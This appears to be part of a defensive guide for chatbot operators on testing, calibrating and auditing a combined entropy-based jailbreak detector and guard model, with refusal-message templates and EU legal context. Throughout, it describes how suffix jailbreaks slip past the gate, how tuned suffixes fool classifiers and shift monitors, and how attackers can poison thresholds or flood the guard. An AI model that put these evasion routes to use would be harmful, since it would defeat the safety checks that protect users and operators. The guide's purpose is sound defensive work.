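In the European Union, the clearest duty to give reasons comes from Article 17 of the Digital Services Act. It covers hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. If such a service restricts a user because that information is illegal or breaks its terms, for example by removing content, suspending part of the service or closing an account, it must explain why. The explanation must cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the law or term the provider relied on, and how the user can contest the decision.

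It is unsettled how far this duty applies to chatbots. A service that saves conversations or lets users share them has some features of hosting, but a model that answers a prompt and stores nothing fits the definition of hosting poorly. Refusing to answer is also not obviously a restriction on information that the user provided. Suspending an account fits Article 17 more closely. A cautious operator would give a full statement of reasons for a suspension and a short notice for a single refusal.

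The General Data Protection Regulation gives people further rights when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One refused prompt is unlikely to have such an effect, but losing an account that someone needs for work might. That person could then usually ask for human review and meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The EU's AI Act also includes a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, which don't normally include ordinary prompt filters. None of these laws clearly requires an operator to reveal an entropy score or a threshold.

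### Model messages

The following messages are suggestions that no study has tested. The operator fills in the brackets and adds a reference number to each message.

| Case | Message |
|---|---|
| Only the entropy detector flags the prompt, and a fallback model answers | "[Fallback model] answered this message because an automated check flagged it. This doesn't mean you did anything wrong. Logs, code and long documents can cause this. You can edit your message and try again, or report a mistake." |
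| The guard labels the prompt unsafe, with or without an entropy alarm | "We can't answer this message because it may break our rule on [category]. Automated checks make mistakes. You can read the rule, change your message or report a mistake." |
| The guard labels the prompt unsafe only after the system removes the suspected text | The same message as for any other unsafe label |
| The wording is ambiguous, and the user can narrow the question | "Part of this request may fall under our rule on [category]. We can help with [permitted topic]. Please tell us more precisely what you need." |
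| The system answers without part of the prompt | "This answer leaves out text from [file or web page] because an automated check flagged it. The answer may be incomplete. You can remove that text and try again, or report a mistake." |
| The system stops an answer partway through | "We stopped this answer because it may break our rule on [category]. The text above is incomplete. You can change your question or report a mistake." |
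| The operator restricts an account | "We have limited your account until [date] because [number] messages appear to have broken our rule on [category]. Automated checks flagged them and a person reviewed them. You can see the messages and appeal here." |
| A harmless user writes in a rare language, and a fallback model answers | "[Fallback model] answered this message because an automated check flagged it. Our checks make more mistakes in some languages, including [language]. You don't need to write in another language. You can ask a person to review this." |

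The refusal is the same whether or not the entropy detector also raised an alarm, so an attacker can't learn from the wording whether it did. The fallback notice is harder to disguise because it has no category, but the operator can make it less revealing by also using it for some borderline guard labels.

In the last case, the operator should show the message in the user's language and have a fluent speaker check the translation, since the model's translation may be unreliable in a language it handles poorly. The system can choose this version based on the prompt's language, whichever detector flagged it, but should use it only for languages where the operator has measured a higher false alarm rate. Someone who regularly writes in such a language may see the notice every day, so the reviewer should be able to turn off the entropy-triggered fallback for that account while leaving the guard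 on.

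## Testing the combined system and keeping it calibrated

A test of the combined system should show which attacks get through, which harmless users it disrupts, and how much computation and delay the checks add. The operator should run the test before launch and repeat it after any change to the models or the traffic.

### Building the test set

The test set needs all four kinds of prompt. If it contained only suffix attacks, the operator would not notice if a gate let plainly worded harmful requests skip the guard. The harmless prompts should come from the operator's own traffic, with extra logs, code, long documents and rare languages. They should also cover sensitive subjects. Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic, so a filter that reacts only to the topic gets half of the prompts wrong.

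Real traffic usually contains some attacks, and the operator has to find them before calling the rest harmless. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) took prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to use as harmless examples. They generated an answer to each prompt, read the 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged, and found 54 jailbreaks. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag only about 20 of the remaining 19,650 prompts, so leaving 54 jailbreaks labelled as harmless would have ruined the measurement.

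If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a test set that matches real traffic would need 300,000 prompts to include 300 attacks. It is easier to collect several hundred examples of each kind of prompt, measure each kind separately, and weight each result by that kind's share of real traffic.

The weights can change the result a lot. In the gating test, about 97% of the suffix attacks that the guard could catch reached it. About 56% of plainly worded harmful requests would have reached it if they scored like harmless prompts. The average share reaching the guard would be 76% with equal numbers of both, but 58% with 20 plain requests for every suffix attack.

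### Running the test

1. Split the prompts into a tuning part and a reporting part. Keep all variants of one attack in the same part, and reserve at least one attack family and one language for reporting.
2. Set the slack, both entropy thresholds and the guard's cut-off on the tuning part, then leave them alone.
3. Run the guard alone, the entropy detector alone and the combined system on the same reporting prompts.
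4. Report missed attacks, wrongful interventions, guard calls and waiting time separately, each with a confidence interval.
5. Repeat these figures for each language, range of prompt lengths and attack family, and for prompts with and without code.
6. Run the system on live traffic for several weeks without letting it act on any prompt.

The comparison in step 3 shows what each detector contributes. Alshaalan and Rodrigues gave no result for the entropy detector alone on their stream of 17,297 prompts. If it had the same 84% recall and 18% false positive rate as in their test with similar harmless prompts, it would have caught about 608 of the 724 attacks but flagged nearly 3,000 harmless prompts, compared with 184 for the first version of Llama Guard.

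Two simple controls are also worth running. One scores prompts by token count alone, as suggested earlier, and the other skips prompts at random. A random gate that skipped the same share of prompts as the entropy gate would have sent the guard about 355 of the 615 attacks the guard could catch, compared with 594 for the entropy gate.

Wang and colleagues also report attack success, false positives, extra delay and extra graphics memory separately. Their delay figure compares average response times. The operator should add the 95th percentile, the response time that only 5% of prompts exceed, because the average can be low even when prompts sent to the guard wait a long time.

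Confidence intervals should be based on a prompt-by-prompt comparison of the systems. In the gating test, the gate added no detections to Llama Guard's and removed about 21 of 615. The interval for that loss is roughly 2% to 5%, which excludes zero. The separate 95% intervals for Llama Guard's recall were 82% to 87% without the gate and 79% to 85% with it. Because these overlap, comparing them could make the loss look like chance.

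Small groups give much wider intervals. If the system wrongly flags 5 of 50 harmless prompts in one language, the true rate could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. An operator needs several hundred prompts in that language to tell whether the system treats its speakers fairly.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues used harmless prompts with higher perplexity, CPD Online's false positive rate fell from 29% to 18%. They tuned a new threshold each time, so this doesn't show how a fixed threshold would perform after such a change. CPD Online's F1 was 0.82 on their own prompts and 0.98 on attack data released with a rival detector.

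An operator who combines the two scores into a probability should check that probability separately for missed attacks, because the average calibration error can be small even if the detector is confidently wrong about the most dangerous prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of instructions hidden in text, measures how confident a detector is when it misses an attack.

The live run in step 6 is called a shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for Anthropic's final system throughout December 2025, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shadow deployment gives realistic figures for escalation and load, but it can't measure recall because nobody knows which live prompts are attacks.

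### Auditing the prompts that the gate skips

Once the system is live, the operator should send a random sample of the skipped prompts to the guard anyway. These audits can run after the user has received the answer, so they add no waiting time. If the gate skips 42% of prompts and the operator audits 1% of those, the audits add about four guard calls per 1,000 prompts.

If an audit of $n$ prompts finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as

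$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. No misses in 73 audits therefore still allows a miss rate of about 4%, and no misses in 3,000 allows about 0.1%.

In the gating test, about 21 of the 7,301 skipped prompts were attacks that Llama Guard would have caught, a miss rate of 0.29%. An audit of 73 skipped prompts would find no attacks about four times out of five. An audit of 3,000 would find about nine, along with about 18 harmless prompts that the guard wrongly labels unsafe, so someone would have to read all of these roughly 27 prompts to tell them apart.

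The miss rate in an audit is a share of skipped prompts, not of attacks, so when attacks are rare, even 3,000 audits without a miss are little evidence that the gate works. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the gate is useless, skipping prompts at random. Then 0.1% of the skipped prompts are harmful, which is about the highest rate consistent with 3,000 clean audits. To show that the gate skips no more than 1% of harmful prompts at this base rate, the operator would need about 126,000 audits without a miss. Measuring the gate's recall on labelled attacks takes much less work. Audits are more useful for finding harmful prompts unlike those in the test set.

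An audit can't reveal the guard's own misses either, because it counts them as harmless. To find them, people or a different model must judge a random sample of the prompts the guard passed, along with the answers to them.

### How detection changes over time

Prompts and models change, so thresholds or training data may stop working well. This is called drift. To measure it, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites. To simulate how jailbreaks spread, the researchers drew the other 3,000 from a set of 76 on a website where users voted for them. They drew ten for each day, favouring those with many votes or a fast-rising count.

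They trained a detector based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of data. When they left it unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Their continuous detector started from the same data, but each week it labelled the new prompts and they retrained it on its own labels.

They also built an unsupervised monitor, which needs no training. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the monitor separates the reusable jailbreak from the request and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests on a test model. It flags the prompt if the answers cover at least five categories of harm. The table gives the miss rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

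| Detector | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta | 13.1% |
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% |
| Unsupervised monitor, counting only jailbreaks that got a harmful answer | 4.1% |
| Unsupervised monitor, counting all jailbreak attempts | 18.5% |

Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as retraining on correct labels, with a miss rate of 0.2% in both cases. But when the first training set covered only a week, the detector retrained on its own labels had a miss rate of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% for one that was never retrained. The low miss rates may be partly due to repetition, because the 3,000 simulated prompts contain only 76 different jailbreaks.

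The continuous detector did badly on suffix attacks, which were absent from its training data. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that got a harmful answer, while the monitor caught 79% and 51%. Retraining a detector on its own labels can help it keep up with gradual change, but it also trains the detector to treat any attack it missed as harmless. Piet and colleagues didn't test an entropy detector, which might catch these attacks because it was designed for suffixes.

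Later work tries to detect new kinds of attack. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that retrains on attacks it classifies as unfamiliar. The guard improved on new attacks without getting worse on familiar prompts. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that monitors the whole stream of prompts. The guard still checks each prompt, while the alarm alerts the operator when the attacks as a group have changed and the system may need recalibration.

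Such alarms can be slow or miss the change. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), suffixes tuned against one classifier scored about 0.01 on it, the same as safe prompts, so monitoring its scores did not expose the attack. The same suffixes raised Llama Guard's average score from 0.05 to 0.78, but a monitor detected the shift in only 14 of 40 trials. An operator should therefore track both detectors' scores and not rely on either to reveal a new attack.

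### When to recalibrate

Some changes are under the operator's control and should always trigger a new calibration.

| Change | Why the old settings may fail |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The entropy baseline comes from it, and it also affects the model's predictions for the user's text |
| Main model, including fine-tuning | Every entropy may change, and a new tokenizer also changes prompt lengths |
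| Chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message starts and ends | It affects predictions and may move the point where the detector starts reading the user's prompt |
| Guard version | The new guard catches different attacks, so the gate's recall, the likelihood ratios and the guard's cut-off all need measuring again |
| Mix of users | Different lengths, languages and base rates change the number of false alarms, the guard's load and what an alarm means |

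Even a small edit to the system prompt can matter. Suppose an edit lowers the baseline in the earlier worked example from 1.2 to 1.0, while the scale stays at 0.8 and the entropies of users' prompts don't change. Every standardized value rises by 0.25, so with no slack the running sum gains 40 in just 160 tokens.

Recomputing the baseline may not be enough, because a system prompt isn't typical of what users write. The operator should also run a stored set of harmless user prompts through the new system and reset each threshold so that the same share of them exceeds it as before. The operator should then rerun the labelled attacks, because restoring the false positive rate doesn't guarantee the old recall.

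The best evidence for this procedure comes from probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that resetting the threshold on stored or fresh harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target after a model update. Some updates cause little trouble. For example, when a Qwen2.5 model was replaced with its instruction-tuned version, the rate stayed within a factor of two. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports much worse failures in classifiers that use embeddings. These classifiers failed when the embeddings drifted by only 1% to 2%, and their confidence scores did not reveal the failure.

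Setting thresholds from unlabelled live traffic is risky because attackers contribute to it. Suppose the system automatically keeps the alarm threshold at the top 2% of scores. If an attacker sends 5% of the traffic, all of it written to score very high, the threshold rises until only the attacker's own prompts exceed it, and other suffix attacks pass without an alarm.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a safer routine for trained probes. After a drift alarm, people label a sample of prompts. The operator fits a repair on some of them and tests it on others, accepting it only if recall and wrongful blocks stay within limits set in advance. If no repair passes, people label more prompts and the operator tries again. If the budget runs out before a repair passes, the operator fine-tunes the classifier. The operator could apply the same acceptance test to an entropy threshold.

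### Tests by informed attackers

Testing with a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness because the people who made them couldn't react to this defence, while real attackers notice what fails and try something else. Operators also adjust their system to the same attacks over time, so results can improve without the system becoming safer. Cunningham and colleagues warn against relying only on synthetic tests for this reason.

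The operator should therefore pay people to attack the complete system, including the fallback model and the limits on repeated attempts, and tell them how both detectors work. In Anthropic's tests, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

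A report on such a test should include:

- what the attackers knew about the system
- how many people took part, for how many hours and with how many queries
- the number of serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, with a confidence interval
- the time to the first one
- how many target questions each attack answered, and in how much detail
- whether each successful attack avoided the gate, misled the guard or both.

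Cunningham and colleagues use vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries as their main measure because the amount of red-teaming differed between systems. The intervals are wide because so few vulnerabilities were found, ranging from 0.003 to 0.021 per 1,000 for the two-stage system and from 0.0001 to 0.028 for the final one. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

Results also depend on who takes part. No participant in the reward programme found one attack that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

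Red-teamers should attack the system as deployed, because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks. For example, a bug might cause a combined system to treat a guard call that times out as a "safe" label.

### Floods of false alarms

An attacker can also use false alarms to deny service to other users. Suppose a service receives 100 prompts a second, its gate sends 58 of them to the guard, and the guard can handle 70. The attacker adds 20 long, odd but harmless prompts a second, all of which reach the guard. The guard now receives 78 prompts a second, so its backlog grows by 480 prompts a minute. A 20% increase in traffic has increased guard calls by 34%.

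If an attacker floods the guard with prompts, letting the excess through unchecked gives the attacker a way past the guard, while refusing it denies service to harmless users. Limiting each account's share of the guard's capacity contains the damage without requiring the operator to identify the attacker, provided the attacker can't open many accounts. When the queue is full, prompts can wait or go to a fallback model with spare capacity. Human reviewers need similar protection. For example, they could read a random sample of alarms from each account instead of all of them.

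### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms rise with prompt length | Too little slack | Increase the slack, then set thresholds by length |
| Guard calls jump after a system prompt change | The detector still uses the old baseline, or the new baseline is lower | Recompute the baseline and reset the thresholds on stored harmless prompts |
| Guard calls drop sharply after a change | The baseline is too high, or the engine returns only the most likely tokens | Send every prompt to the guard until the entropies of stored prompts look right |
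| Alarms cluster in one language or among programmers | The calibration set contains too little of that text | Add such prompts, recalibrate and report their false positive rate separately |
| Guard calls rise slowly without any system change | Users are sending longer or different prompts | Compare recent prompts with the calibration set and recalibrate |
| Audits find more harmful prompts among those skipped | More plainly worded requests, or suffixes that barely raise entropy | Add a semantic screen or run the guard on every prompt |
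| More prompts with an alarm and a "safe" label | A new attack that misleads the guard, or more logs and code | Run the guard again without the suspected text and have people read a sample |
| Unsafe labels jump after a guard update | A different policy or cut-off | Run the labelled test set again and adjust the cut-off |
| Waiting times rise faster than traffic | A flood of false alarms, or too little guard capacity | Limit each account's share of the guard and add capacity |
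| Good test results, but red-teamers succeed quickly | The operator has tuned the system to a fixed set of attacks | Use the new attacks for tuning and collect fresh ones for reporting |
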